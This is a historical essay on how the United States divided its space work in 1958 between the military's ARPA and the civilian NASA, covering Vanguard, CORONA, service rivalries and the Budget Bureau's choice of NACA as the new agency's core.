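# The 1958 division of American space work between civilian NASA and the military's ARPA

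## Who ran American space work before 1958?

In 1958 the United States divided its space work between two new agencies. The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February and gave it the military space projects. The civilian National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October under the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which President Dwight Eisenhower had signed in July. Before 1958 there was no such division. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each had rockets and ideas about satellites, civilian scientists wanted instruments in orbit, and a long-established civilian research agency studied flight but had no satellite project. In the online edition of its administrative history, NASA (2023) writes that the lack of an integrated space program was probably one of the main reasons the Soviet Union reached orbit first, with Sputnik,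 on 4 October 1957.

### Military rockets, civilian instruments

The division of space work between the military and civilian scientists began with captured German missiles. At the end of the Second World War, Colonel Holger Toftoy of the Army acquired the parts and papers for more than 100 V-2s, the ballistic missiles that Germany had fired at England and the Low Countries. When the Army began launching them at White Sands, New Mexico, Toftoy invited scientists to supply the payloads, for anything from upper-atmosphere measurements to radar experiments. According to the space historian Dwayne Day's *Invitation to Struggle* (1996), that invitation gave rise to both an American community of space scientists and the practice of civilians building payloads for the military to fly. By September 1957 this practice had become close to a policy. The armed services would launch and support every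 satellite, and civilians at universities or under the National Academy of Sciences would build the scientific ones.

The Army had the most experienced rocket builders. Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, came to the United States after the war with many German colleagues, and by 1956 the team worked at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama. The Army's Redstone, with a range of 200 miles, was the only sizable American missile in service when Sputnik flew. Von Braun had been writing satellite proposals since 1945. In a secret 1954 report, he argued that existing missile parts could launch a satellite, and in the spring of 1956 his team asked permission to try it with a Jupiter-C rocket. The administration refused that summer. The White House had forbidden the Huntsville agency to develop satellites.

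The team carried on anyway. In November 1956 Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's closest associates, asked the Iowa physicist James Van Allen about instruments that a Jupiter-C could carry. Van Allen sent back a list in February 1957, which went on to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL had started in the late 1930s as a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology and now worked under contract to the Army. Its engineers began building a satellite in secret and, according to Day, against orders.

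The officially approved satellite project was the Navy's Vanguard. The Naval Research Laboratory ran it, using a new rocket that drew on the Navy's research rockets, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences oversaw the science. Vanguard was the American satellite project for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide study of the Earth that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

The Air Force made the boldest claim to space but had achieved rather little there. In 1946 General Curtis LeMay, who apparently wanted to keep the Navy out of the field, gave Project RAND, the Army Air Forces' think tank, three weeks to study satellites. RAND's engineers concluded that existing technology was good enough to build one. They also pointed out that a satellite could serve as an observation craft, which no enemy could bring down without mastering similar techniques. In January 1948 General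 Hoyt Vandenberg signed a statement that the newly independent Air Force "has logical responsibility for the Satellite", which the Army either never heard of or ignored.

More RAND studies led to Weapons System 117L (WS-117L), a reconnaissance satellite that would ride on an Atlas missile. The development plan of April 1956 called for full operation by 1963, but funding fell short. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which took charge of American spy satellites in 1961, has published the project's funding record. The project office initially received $3 million in 1956. It asked for $28 million for that fiscal year and ended up with $13.9 million. In September 1957, a month before Sputnik, Air Force headquarters told the office to limit research spending on WS-117L to $10 million for the year.

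To explain why early space work was so limited, Day points to the bomber generals who dominated the Air Force and to Donald Quarles, its civilian secretary from 1955, who thought reconnaissance satellites were promising but a long way off. Eisenhower's officials also wanted the subject kept quiet. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's long-range missile program, brought up satellites in a public talk in February 1957, and the defense secretary's office ordered him never to use the word "space" again.

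The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) was a civilian research agency that later became the core of NASA. Congress created it on 3 March 1915 to "supervise and direct the scientific study of the problems of flight". By 1958 it had about 8,000 staff and, according to *Birth of NASA*, a chapter in one of NASA's own histories, an appropriation of more than $100 million. It had research centers at Langley in Virginia, Ames in California and Lewis in Ohio, an aircraft test range at Muroc in California and a rocket range at Wallops in Virginia.

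NACA's leaders claimed that almost half of its effort at the time of Sputnik was "space related". This was a generous label for work that cost less than $35 million a year and was mostly advanced research, much of it on structures and propulsion in support of the Defense Department's missiles. The big exception was the X-15, a rocket plane for flights to the edge of space, which NACA had begun in 1954 with the Air Force and the Navy. NACA, the only civilian agency involved, was thus used to working with the military but had never run anything like a satellite program.

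### Why the first satellite had to look scientific

Eisenhower had his own reason for wanting a scientific satellite to go first. In 1954 he asked a group of advisers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how the country could guard against surprise attack. The intelligence panel, under Edwin Land of Polaroid, recognized that flying over the Soviet Union to photograph it would break international law, and Soviet forces were already shooting at American planes along the border. The law on satellites was less clear, because nobody had settled where a country's airspace ended. If a harmless scientific satellite passed over every country without objection, it would set a precedent, which the panel called "Freedom of Space", and reconnaissance satellites could follow under it. The National Security Council took up the idea in May 1955 in a policy paper,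 NSC 5520. The paper, reprinted in NASA's collection of historical documents, *Exploring the Unknown*, calls for a small scientific satellite under international auspices, to emphasize its peaceful purposes. It also rules out any arrangement implying that a country beneath the orbit must first give consent. The satellite and much of the data on its orbit would be public, but the means of launching it would be secret.

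In July 1955 the White House announced the project. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955), issued on behalf of the president, described it as a contribution to the Geophysical Year whose data would benefit scientists of all nations, an accurate but incomplete description.

The wish to look peaceful also counted against the Army. A Defense Department committee compared the services' proposals and turned down von Braun's, partly because his rocket was plainly a weapon, while the Navy's came out of pure research. Other reasons were the Navy's better satellite instruments, rivalry between the services, and some Americans' lingering resentment of the Germans at Huntsville. Historians disagree about how much overflight mattered in the original decision. NSC 5520 discusses prestige at least as much as overflight, and warns of the damage if the Soviet Union launched a satellite first.

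The motives behind early American space work were mixed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), for example, put $2.5 million into Vanguard, a civilian science project on a Navy rocket. In 1996 Day could only guess at the reason, but the CIA has since released two papers that explain it. In Bissell (1955), a memorandum, Richard Bissell, who managed the agency's U-2 spy plane, argued that the satellite was more than a military venture, so the parts of government that fought the cold war by other means should help to pay. He compared the contribution to buying stock in an enterprise in which the agency wanted a lasting interest. In *Letter to the Honorable Rowland R. Hughes from Allen W. Dulles*, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, put the request to the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that controlled spending. He expected the launch to bring a propaganda gain and a wealth of basic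 data for future reconnaissance satellites.

By 1957, $2.5 million was small compared with the expected cost of Project Vanguard. NSC 5520 had allowed $15 to $20 million for the whole project. In *Project Vanguard*, a memorandum to Eisenhower, budget director Percival Brundage (1957) put the likely total at $110 million and warned that it might reach $150 or $200 million. He added that the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research, were both very reluctant to keep paying and that each was quite happy for the other to do so.

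The dispute over funding the satellite reached the president on 10 May 1957. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Defense Secretary Charles Wilson argued that the satellite was pure research because the government had promised to share its findings with the whole world. He said his department could not properly pay for it from emergency funds meant for projects vital to national defense. Alan Waterman, who directed the National Science Foundation, said Defense had the clearer obligation. Wilson complained that the program had "too many promoters and no bankers". Eisenhower complained about "gold-plated" instruments, since he wanted something in orbit for the country's prestige, but he saw no way to back out and sent both agencies to Congress to ask for the money together.

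The histories differ on whether Vanguard was underfunded. NASA writes of its "shoestring" status, while Day calls it the only satellite program with all the money it needed. Brundage's figures mostly support Day, although the money came late and in pieces. But Vanguard lacked priority, because Eisenhower's officials had decided from the start that it must not interfere with the long-range missiles. John Hagen, who ran the project, later told senators that he had asked for a higher priority in 1955 and never received an answer.

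### Sputnik and the scramble for space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. The launch did not surprise American intelligence, and it even helped Eisenhower. Six days later Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council (1957) that the Soviets "have now proved very helpful" on freedom of space. Their satellite had passed over practically every nation on earth, and no government had protested. Eisenhower told his officials, who would soon face Congress and the press, to say that the United States had a good plan and would stick to it.

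The public was much less calm, and the launch of Sputnik 2 on 3 November made things worse. The satellite weighed 1,121 pounds, about six times as much as the first, and carried a dog named Laika. On 7 November Eisenhower went on television to reassure the country and announced that Killian would become his special assistant for science and technology. Killian also became chair of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a panel of scientists that now reported directly to the White House.

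A day after the speech, the new defense secretary, Neil McElroy, ordered the Army to prepare two satellite launches. Von Braun had been lobbying him for a month, starting at an October dinner they were both attending when the news of Sputnik arrived.

Vanguard still had the first try. On 6 December 1957 the complete rocket made its first test flight. It was shown on live television, which the White House had urged over the engineers' muted protests. The rocket rose about a yard, fell back and exploded. On 31 January 1958 a Jupiter-C from Huntsville put Explorer 1 into orbit. JPL had begun the satellite without permission, and it carried a radiation detector for Van Allen. As in Toftoy's V-2 arrangement, the Army provided the rocket and a professor provided the instrument. A Vanguard satellite reached orbit on 17 March.

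The shock led the Pentagon to release money that years of briefings had failed to secure. On 10 October the Air Force's civilian secretary approved $47.5 million for WS-117L, nearly five times the limit that headquarters had set five weeks earlier. Quarles hesitated, and headquarters froze most of the new money for a while. But on 1 November, according to the funding record that the NRO published, the secretary of defense let the project go ahead as fast as good management allowed.

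By then each service was trying to claim a role in space. On 10 October the Air Force combined three studies of piloted spacecraft into one project, Dyna-Soar, short for "dynamic soaring". On 26 October the Army proposed its own reconnaissance satellite, Janus, which would watch the Soviet Union by television. Janus was based on a design that the electronics company RCA had entered unsuccessfully in the competition for WS-117L. On 10 December the Air Force set up a Directorate of Astronautics, but it had to revoke the order three days later, after Quarles and others objected. Career officers were enthusiastic about space, but their civilian superiors mostly shared the doubts of Eisenhower, who worried that the services cared more about taking over new areas than about their existing missions.

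On 7 January 1958, the day Eisenhower asked Congress for the money to start ARPA, McElroy asked all three services to list the space projects they wanted. Von Braun's agency proposed reconnaissance, weather observation, basic science and a family of large rockets that could, among other uses, drop supplies to paratroopers behind enemy lines. The Navy, which already had Vanguard, was willing to take on more. The Air Force asked for early-warning satellites, space planes and nuclear rockets to service bases on the Moon. Soon afterward it also asked for a way to put an American in space before Dyna-Soar could. Members of PSAC felt a duty to ridicule the wilder ideas. Air Force officers took McElroy's request as a sign that their service was about to become the lead agency for space.

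## What was ARPA set up to do, and why did it lose its space role?

The Air Force officers who expected to lead in space had misread the request for their plans. William Holaday, who directed missile programs for McElroy, wanted the three services' plans so that he could brief the head of a new agency that would rank above them all. According to the USAF Historical Division Liaison Office's *An Air Force History of Space Activities* (1964), the Air Force sent Holaday a ten-year program that would cost an extra $1.2 billion in fiscal 1959 alone and asked him to approve it, but never got a reply.

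McElroy had described the new agency, which he called the Defense Special Projects Agency, to a congressional committee on 20 November 1957. He wanted it to control all military research on satellites and ballistic missile defense. Because it would sit above the services, it could also limit their rivalry. Day traces the idea to Eisenhower's scientific advisers, who apparently raised it in mid-October. It suited the president, who had wondered aloud that month whether missiles needed a fourth service of their own and by February 1958 deeply regretted having left them with the existing services.

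The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke for the services, objected. Day says their letter reached McElroy on 6 December, while the USAF Historical Division Liaison Office dates their objection to 25 November. The chiefs would accept an office that made policy, but opposed an agency with its own power to develop systems and sign contracts because they thought this would make it harder to move a new system from development into use. Schriever agreed, and added that such an agency would duplicate what his own organization could already do. McElroy overruled them all, with Eisenhower's support.

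### Directive 5105.15

McElroy's general counsel believed the secretary already had the legal power to create the agency. Both houses of Congress doubted this but did not want to delay him. On 7 February 1958 McElroy issued Defense Department Directive 5105.15, which created the agency under its new name, ARPA. Five days later Eisenhower signed a law that gave McElroy the authority to create it.

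The directive put ARPA in charge of "such advanced projects in the field of research and development" as the secretary chose to assign. ARPA could have the services or other government agencies do the work, or it could contract with outside institutions and individuals. With the secretary's approval, it could also acquire test facilities. McElroy assigned the fields separately. *ARPA is born*, a page by the agency, now called DARPA, lists the first three as space technology, missile defense and solid propellants. Because space was an assignment, a secretary could withdraw it without closing the agency.

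Defense Media Network's *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure* quotes Tony Tether, a former director, as saying that ARPA's charter was simply to prevent technological surprise. It also quotes a more administrative reason from Eisenhower's State of the Union address of 9 January 1958. The president said that some advanced projects needed "single control" and that McElroy would bring the department's satellite and anti-missile work into one organization. The two explanations are compatible, but Eisenhower's is closer to what McElroy had told Congress.

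From February to September 1958, ARPA was in effect the national space agency. It held the civilian projects as well as the military ones because no other agency was ready to take them. The law of 12 February let the Defense Department run any space project the president designated, military or not, for one year. Congress wanted Vanguard and other peaceful projects to continue while it decided what kind of civilian body should run them. When Eisenhower approved ARPA's first space projects on 24 March, he told McElroy that they would be reviewed if a civilian agency were created.

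### How ARPA ran its projects

Roy Johnson, a General Electric executive, became ARPA's first director. He had no laboratories and only a small staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, supplied much of that staff on contract, about 40 people under the physicist Herbert York. York had worked on thermonuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California and became Johnson's chief scientist.

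On 27 March Johnson told the service secretaries how he intended to work. He would not build facilities in the near future, but he claimed the right to take over service laboratories if he needed them. Once McElroy had assigned him a project, he would give it, whole or in parts, to whichever organization could do it best. He would also send instructions to field organizations, such as von Braun's agency in Huntsville and Schriever's Ballistic Missile Division in California, without going through their headquarters. Wilber Brucker, the secretary of the Army, had suggested this to save time, but Air Force officers blamed it on civilian advisers who did not understand military procedure.

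The instructions were numbered ARPA Orders. Johnson issued the first three on the day of his memorandum, and by 1 October there were 22. In a later order, dated 16 December, ARPA (1958) cites Directive 5105.15 and asks the secretary of the Air Force to continue a satellite project "on behalf of" ARPA, with further details to follow. The Air Force supplied officers and contractors, while ARPA controlled the project and its money.

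Projects arrived quickly in the spring of 1958. On 1 May the Defense Department moved all its satellite and space-vehicle programs to ARPA, including Vanguard, and WS-117L followed formally on 30 June. The main space projects of ARPA's first year were these:

| Project | Purpose | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Four satellites (ARPA Order 1) | Science, a guidance experiment, cloud observation and one highly visible "propaganda" satellite | Army Ballistic Missile Agency |
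| Three lunar probes (Order 2) | Shots at the Moon | Air Force Ballistic Missile Division |
| Scanning system (Order 3) | Equipment for the lunar probes | Naval Ordnance Test Station |
| Vanguard | Satellites for the International Geophysical Year | Navy |
| Sentry, later Samos | Reconnaissance by camera and by picking up electronic signals | Air Force |
| Midas | Infrared detection of missile launches | Air Force |
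| Discoverer | Officially, tests of satellite equipment and of capsule recovery | Air Force |
| Communications satellites | Military messages | Air Force (vehicle), Army Signal Corps (payload) |
| Transit | Navigation | Navy and Air Force |
| Tiros | Weather observation | Army, later with Air Force help |
| Saturn, at first Juno V | A booster (the rocket's first stage) with 1.5 million pounds of thrust | Army Ballistic Missile Agency |
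| Bomb-powered vehicle | Study of a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions | Air Force |

Sentry, Midas and Discoverer were all parts of WS-117L, which Johnson broke into separate projects in September 1958.

Much of ARPA's space work was public, despite the agency's reputation for total secrecy. Vanguard's data belonged to an international scientific program. The lunar probes and the weather satellite had no secret purpose, and neither did Project Score, which put an entire Atlas missile into orbit in December 1958 to broadcast a recorded Christmas message from Eisenhower. In April 1958 York explained to a congressional committee how ARPA was sorting its projects into military and civilian ones. The projects closed to the public included the reconnaissance satellites and Argus, a series of nuclear explosions high above the South Atlantic, which ARPA took over on 4 April. The same small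 staff handled both the public and the secret projects.

### CORONA and the CIA

ARPA lost full control of the most sensitive project within a day of the agency's founding. On 7 February Killian and Land met Eisenhower and his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, to discuss reconnaissance. WS-117L was years from being useful, so they proposed to fill the gap with a simpler satellite that would take photographs on film and drop the film to Earth in a capsule. The Air Force had shown little interest in such a satellite in the summer of 1957, but in November, after Sputnik, it proposed to launch one on a Thor intermediate-range missile by March 1959.

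Eisenhower accepted the idea but did not leave it with the Air Force. At a second meeting, on 8 February, he insisted that ARPA house the work, "doing what CIA wanted them to do". This was the start of CORONA. Day reads the decision as a transfer from the Air Force to the CIA, like the one that had given the agency the U-2 in 1954. Day is right about who was in charge, but ARPA and the Air Force remained essential to the work. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes CORONA as a joint undertaking that the CIA and ARPA both paid for, and the Air Force launched the satellites, known publicly only as Discoverer, under ARPA's orders.

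Most of the Air Force did not know what had happened. On 28 February, three weeks after Eisenhower's decision, Johnson told the service that he was rejecting the interim satellite on a Thor and wanted it to work on the larger version, which would use an Atlas. CORONA was an interim satellite on a Thor, so the rejection probably helped to hide it. Even in a classified 1964 history, the USAF Historical Division Liaison Office reported the rejection at face value and said Discoverer's purposes were to test equipment and to study how mice and small primates reacted to weightlessness. CORONA recovered its first film in August 1960, after a run of failures, and continued until 1972.

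This left two chains of command for space reconnaissance. Orders for Sentry, the larger satellite, went from the secretary of defense through ARPA to the Air Force. For CORONA, the CIA decided what the satellite should do, and the Air Force provided the means of launching it under orders from ARPA.

### The services push back

The Air Force had tried hard to keep WS-117L. Its civilian secretary, James Douglas, asked McElroy for it in November 1957 and again on 1 February 1958, when he enclosed a draft directive for McElroy to sign. McElroy answered neither letter. After two more appeals, he replied on 24 February that work on WS-117L should go faster, but under ARPA. By July, when the Air Force finally got permission to open a headquarters office for space, the office's director was responsible for little more than seven studies, two of them on military uses of the Moon.

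Air Force engineers and contractors still did a large share of the space work, because ARPA handed much of it back to them. But the Air Force had lost the power to decide what to build and how the parts fitted together. Its officers complained most about "splintering", Johnson's habit of dividing one project among several organizations.

Communications satellites show why they objected. In October 1958 Johnson gave the Air Force the vehicle and the Army Signal Corps the payload. The Air Force wanted polar orbits so it could reach its bombers in the far north, while the Army and Navy wanted satellites above the equator to carry messages to and from forces overseas. The interim Army and Navy design could not serve anyone beyond 75 degrees north. The argument went on until March 1959, when Johnson approved three separate systems. The services would have disagreed about orbits under any arrangement,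 so it is hard to blame the whole dispute on splintering, but dividing the hardware meant they had to agree before anyone could build it.

The Air Force sometimes kept a project by making only modest claims about what it could do. It held on to Dyna-Soar, its piloted glider, by maintaining that the craft could not quite reach orbit. An Air Force officer wrote that this argument had so far thwarted ARPA's "overtures" to take over the program.

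ARPA lost projects and authority over the following months. NASA took over its scientific satellites and lunar probes in October 1958 and other projects later. Little of ARPA's original space program remained except WS-117L, although new military projects soon brought the total back to 11. Meanwhile Congress had created a more senior post in the Pentagon, the director of defense research and engineering, with authority over research throughout the department. Eisenhower gave it to York in December, and for a while nobody was sure whether York or Johnson, his former chief, ranked higher. On 17 March 1959 a revised Directive 5105.15 placed ARPA's projects under York's supervision, on the same terms as those of the services, and Johnson no longer spoke for the secretary of defense on space research.

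This change probably mattered more than the complaints about Johnson's methods, some of which ARPA had already addressed. By the end of 1958 it had gone back to dealing with the Air Force through normal channels. The Army and Navy, which had opposed ARPA at first, thought it was doing well and were not eager for it to close. Schriever also praised its work, but in January 1959 he said it should close by the end of June. He argued that York's office could set policy and the services could do their own research, as they did for land, sea and air. His proposal was close to what the Joint Chiefs had asked for in 1957, and York's appointment had made it practical.

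### McElroy's decision of September 1959

By early 1959 several satellites were far enough along that someone would soon have to operate them. ARPA was a research agency, so the secretary of defense had to choose an operator. In February the Air Force asked to operate Sentry, and later Midas.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, made a rival proposal on 22 April for a single military space agency under the Joint Chiefs. He argued that space could not be divided and that operations there would become very large. The agency would coordinate every facility for launching and operating space vehicles, including the three national missile ranges. The Army agreed with Burke, but General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, objected that the existing combatant commands should operate satellites. White was also protecting a claim he had made to Congress in February, that air and space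 formed one continuous region, "aerospace", in which the Air Force must continue to operate. A joint command would have given the Army and Navy a permanent place in that region.

On 29 May McElroy asked the Joint Chiefs for a recommendation, and on 24 July they told him they could not agree. On 13 August he told them he thought the department planned too few satellite launches through 1963 to justify a joint command, and that the Air Force should probably carry out all of them. The chiefs still could not agree, so McElroy decided alone.

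His memorandum of 18 September 1959 rejected the joint command and divided the work among the services instead. The Department of Defense's *Development of Space Systems*, a memorandum of July 1961, quotes its main terms. The Air Force became responsible for developing, producing and launching boosters, and for fitting satellites to them, "except for such research and development as may be conducted by ARPA". The secretary would assign each payload separately. The Air Force received the early-warning and reconnaissance satellites, the Navy received navigation and the Army received communications. The Army and Navy would pay the Air Force for the boosters they used.

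The news became public five days later. *U.S. Space Research*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch from Washington, describes the Air Force as the nation's official space force of the future, and its reporter wonders what will become of von Braun's team. In an interview with Defense Media Network, the historian Michael Neufeld says that the Army later transferred its main space assets to NASA, which left the Air Force dominant in military space. The interview article also credits York with influencing McElroy, who wanted to settle why the Army was running a large rocket program at all.

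ARPA had controlled military space work for about nineteen months, and its authority declined gradually after that. The memorandum assigned responsibility for particular satellites but did not immediately return full control of research to the services. In a later memorandum, *Army Satellite and Space Requirements* (6 November 1959), ARPA's director still gave the Navy and Air Force permission to brief the Army on the satellites they were developing for ARPA.

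McElroy's successors kept his main decision. In June 1960 the Department of Defense's *Coordination of Satellite and Space Vehicle Operations* (1960) reaffirmed the 1959 decisions and again found no need for a joint military organization to control space systems. In March 1961 the department's *Development of Space Systems* went further. It allowed any service or defense agency to do preliminary research on space, but gave the Air Force the job of developing new projects once the secretary had approved them. The secretary could make exceptions only in unusual circumstances. Existing assignments, such as the Navy's Transit, did not change.

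### The NRO, and ARPA after space

The Air Force's victory did not give its uniformed Air Staff control of reconnaissance. The Air Staff had spent two years trying to recover the Sentry satellite, now called Samos, from ARPA, but by the autumn of 1960 the Air Force's civilian secretary had taken direct charge of the project. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Ballistic Missile Committee*, his September memorandum to the chief of staff, refers to his own office's functions for Samos and preserves a direct channel between his missile committee and the development teams at Inglewood, California.

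On 6 September 1961 the Defense Department and the CIA agreed to manage their reconnaissance programs together through a new National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), directed jointly by Joseph Charyk, the under secretary of the Air Force, and Bissell of the CIA. The NRO brought CORONA and Samos into one secret organization, which the government did not acknowledge until 1992. Within four years of Sputnik, the United States had three space programs. NASA ran the civilian one, the Air Force ran most of the openly military one, and the NRO ran the spy satellites.

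ARPA survived because its directive had never limited it to space. Neufeld says it became a small agency "for exotic ideas". It kept its missile defense work, including a large experimental radar, begun in 1959, that steered its beam by computer instead of moving its antenna. In 1961 ARPA started an observatory on a mountaintop in Hawaii to photograph satellites and objects re-entering the atmosphere.

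ARPA also funded unclassified university research in materials science. In 1960 it gave Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania four-year renewable contracts for laboratories in the field, and nine more contracts followed around the country. DARPA credits this work with helping to establish materials science as a field. In 1961 the agency began Project Agile, a counterinsurgency research program in Southeast Asia that lasted until 1974 and covered rifles, flamethrowers, defoliation and psychological warfare.

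## Why did Eisenhower choose a separate civilian agency?

ARPA's founding in February 1958 settled who would run the military's space projects, but not who would run the rest, such as scientific satellites and probes to the Moon. Killian had been working on that question since he joined the White House, and in late December 1957 he asked the Bureau of the Budget to plan the organization. The bureau had advised presidents on how to organize the executive branch since 1939. William Finan, who led its staff of about 20 management specialists, took charge of the planning. *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (2023), by his son, William Finan III, is a detailed account of the bureau's part. *Organizing for Exploration*, by the historian Sylvia Kraemer, reprints the main memoranda that Eisenhower's advisers wrote on the question.

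### The four options

In early February 1958, the elder Finan's staff compared four possible homes for civilian space research: the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, a new department of science and technology, and an agency built on NACA.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the country's nuclear work, had strong supporters in Congress. Senators Clinton Anderson and Albert Gore had each introduced a bill to put it in charge of space work. The commission knew how to manage large research contracts, could hire outside the civil service rules and was already developing a nuclear rocket engine. But rockets would burn chemical fuel for years to come, and the commission knew almost nothing about building or flying them. S. Paul Johnston, an aeronautics expert on Killian's staff, also feared that a second huge program would weaken the first. On 3 February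 Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, met Killian, the bureau's officials and Eisenhower's chief of staff, Sherman Adams. They decided that the commission should not lead.

Senator Hubert Humphrey and two colleagues introduced a bill to create a science department, which would have represented space research in the cabinet. It would have combined the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Science Foundation, the Patent Office, the National Bureau of Standards and parts of the Smithsonian Institution. The Bureau of the Budget doubted that science was a sound basis for a department, and it expected a fight in Congress that would delay the space program too long.

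The bureau rejected the Defense Department because civilian space research would produce benefits that had little to do with the department's main work. It also thought the Pentagon already had too much to do.

The remaining candidate was NACA, which had roughly 2,000 scientists and engineers, and laboratories and test facilities worth $300 million. It could start at once, and the world already knew it as a civilian agency. It also badly wanted the work, because without a role in space it would have had only aircraft and missiles to study, and its best people might have left. In January its governing committee had resolved that space flight fell within NACA's original 1915 charter.

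NACA also had serious weaknesses. It was short of experts in electronics and space medicine and had rarely managed a large development contract. Johnston reported estimates that large space boosters and similar projects might cost $500 million to $1 billion a year, several times what NACA spent. A committee of scientists and engineers ran NACA and chose its director. This arrangement suited careful research, but the elder Finan thought it did not suit a program under intense political pressure. He wanted "a drastically different and much more powerful agency" built on NACA's foundation and led by one person who answered to the president. Killian, most of his fellow scientists and NACA's leaders at first preferred a governing board. Killian accepted the bureau's view in February, but NACA's leaders resisted for several more weeks.

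Enid Bok, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who interviewed both Killian and the elder Finan, concluded in 1963 that the bureau made the comparison partly to strengthen the case for NACA. Killian's scientists were also coming to favor NACA. According to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, a panel under James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories talked to NACA's leaders and then, in late February, advised PSAC to build the new agency around NACA. York, soon to be ARPA's chief scientist, had been pressing for nonprofit contractors such as JPL to run the research instead. The bureau replied that NACA could sign such contracts itself.

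### The case for the Defense Department

The Defense Department already had nearly everything a space program needed. The most experienced engineers worked for the armed services or their contractors, and the rockets and launch sites were military. A new agency would have to borrow these resources, duplicate them or take them from missile programs.

Killian himself made much of this case in his first paper on the subject, *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (1957). He wrote that rocket engines, testing and launching were so closely tied to missiles that Defense might have to keep them, and he thought it unwise for an independent agency to build its own test facilities. He also found it hard to name any space research, however pure, that would not help the military in some way. He concluded that it was "entirely feasible" for Defense to sponsor both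 kinds of work.

Killian also described how the Pentagon might support basic science. It could set up a central space laboratory with a very broad charter, modeled on Los Alamos, which did both basic research and weapons work for the Atomic Energy Commission. The new laboratory could also pay for research at civilian institutions. Supporters of the Defense Department could therefore answer the charge that generals would fund only weapons.

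The second argument was speed. Johnston thought ARPA could take on the whole program with very little new legislation. A completely new agency would need a law, laboratories and a staff, which it would recruit from a small pool of experts who already had important jobs. With the Soviet Union ahead, even a few months seemed to matter. Killian later recalled that von Braun and his commander at Huntsville, Major General John Medaris, argued strenuously that civilian control would be a "terrible mistake" because it would lose time.

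Medaris told a House committee in April that dividing the program would also require more coordination between departments. Two agencies would want the same engines, contractors and launch pads, and each would need to know what the other was building. Only the president could settle their disagreements. Eisenhower was particularly open to this argument because he had just created ARPA to stop the three services from duplicating one another's work.

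Defense officials were willing to include NACA. At a White House meeting on 3 February, Quarles, still deputy secretary of defense, proposed that Defense lead the space program while NACA solved particular technical problems for it. The two had worked this way on aircraft for decades, and had produced good ones. The drawback was that the armed services, as NACA's customers, would decide what to fly.

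### The case for a civilian agency

The disagreement was over who should choose the missions; everyone on the civilian side accepted that the hardware was military. According to the State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, Killian told Republican leaders around the beginning of April, after the decision, that peaceful research would depend on Defense Department missiles for a long time but should still take place outside the department.

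Killian worried mainly that military sponsors would choose missions for military reasons. He thought that research with no practical purpose, such as astronomy and the study of the Earth, might turn out to matter most. The Pentagon had given some grounds for this worry in 1957, when it resisted paying for Vanguard. If it was reluctant to pay for one small scientific satellite, it was unlikely to protect a large program of them when money ran short.

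Killian also feared losing the best scientists and wanted a program that would attract "our best scientific minds" and not only the "space cadets". Time reported that most scientists accepted that defense needs should come first in space research but strongly opposed giving the Pentagon the whole program. Johnston added that a civilian program inside ARPA would have difficulty avoiding security rules, and those rules could keep Americans out of international projects.

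The danger that scientists would have stayed away from a military program is easy to overstate. They had been flying instruments on Army rockets since the V-2s, and had mostly welcomed the opportunity. In 1958 they objected to military control of the entire field, including the choice of experiments and the right to discuss the results.

The third reason for a civilian agency was how the program would look abroad. Killian wrote in December that military control would label American basic research as military and make the country appear to be shaping all of it to military ends. His March 1958 memorandum with the budget director and Nelson Rockefeller made the same point, calling Defense a military agency "in law and in the eyes of the world". The administration was thinking particularly of neutral countries, where Soviet successes had damaged confidence in American technology. Unlike the worry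 about scientists, this concern applied however well the Pentagon treated research, because any program run by the secretary of defense would look military.

Eisenhower gave two reasons for making the agency civilian in his 2 April message asking Congress to create it, which the National Park Service's *Eisenhower and NASA* quotes. He wanted the full cooperation of scientists "at home and abroad", and he wrote that a civilian setting would emphasize the nation's concern for peaceful and scientific uses of space.

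The civilian side had a weaker answer on coordination. The elder Finan's staff believed that agencies with overlapping programs could usually settle their differences through ordinary channels, and that the president could decide the rest. They also pointed to NACA's long and friendly relations with the armed services. But NACA had been the junior partner, doing research the services asked for. Killian wanted the new agency to have what he called the "dominating position" in space, so NACA's history was a poor guide to how the Pentagon would behave.

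Killian and his colleagues conceded that NACA could not quickly carry out the flights that might be needed to protect American prestige. They proposed that the armed services keep flying those missions until the new agency was ready, with NACA choosing and monitoring the civilian ones.

### From 4 February to 5 March

On 4 February Eisenhower met Vice President Richard Nixon, Killian and the Republican leaders of Congress. Notes by his aide Arthur Minnich, *Legislative Leadership Meeting, Supplementary Notes* (1958), show that Eisenhower was leaning toward the Pentagon. A bill then before Congress would have put a space agency inside the Defense Department, and someone at the meeting asked whether it should be independent instead. Eisenhower wanted to avoid duplication and thought defense had priority for the present. He suggested that Defense could be the "operational agent" for the non-military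 work, taking orders from a group of civilian scientists.

Killian had reservations about how much interest the military would take in peaceful research. Nixon was firmer, saying that the country's posture before the world would be better if an agency entirely separate from the military did the non-military research.

Killian thought the Soviet Union might send a probe to the Moon next. He said the United States could do so in 1960, or perhaps in 1959 with a crash program. Senator William Knowland of California wanted to hurry because of the psychological effect. Eisenhower was willing to try it with an existing missile or a nearly ready one, but he did not want to spend unlimited money on projects with no early benefit to national security. He said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon."

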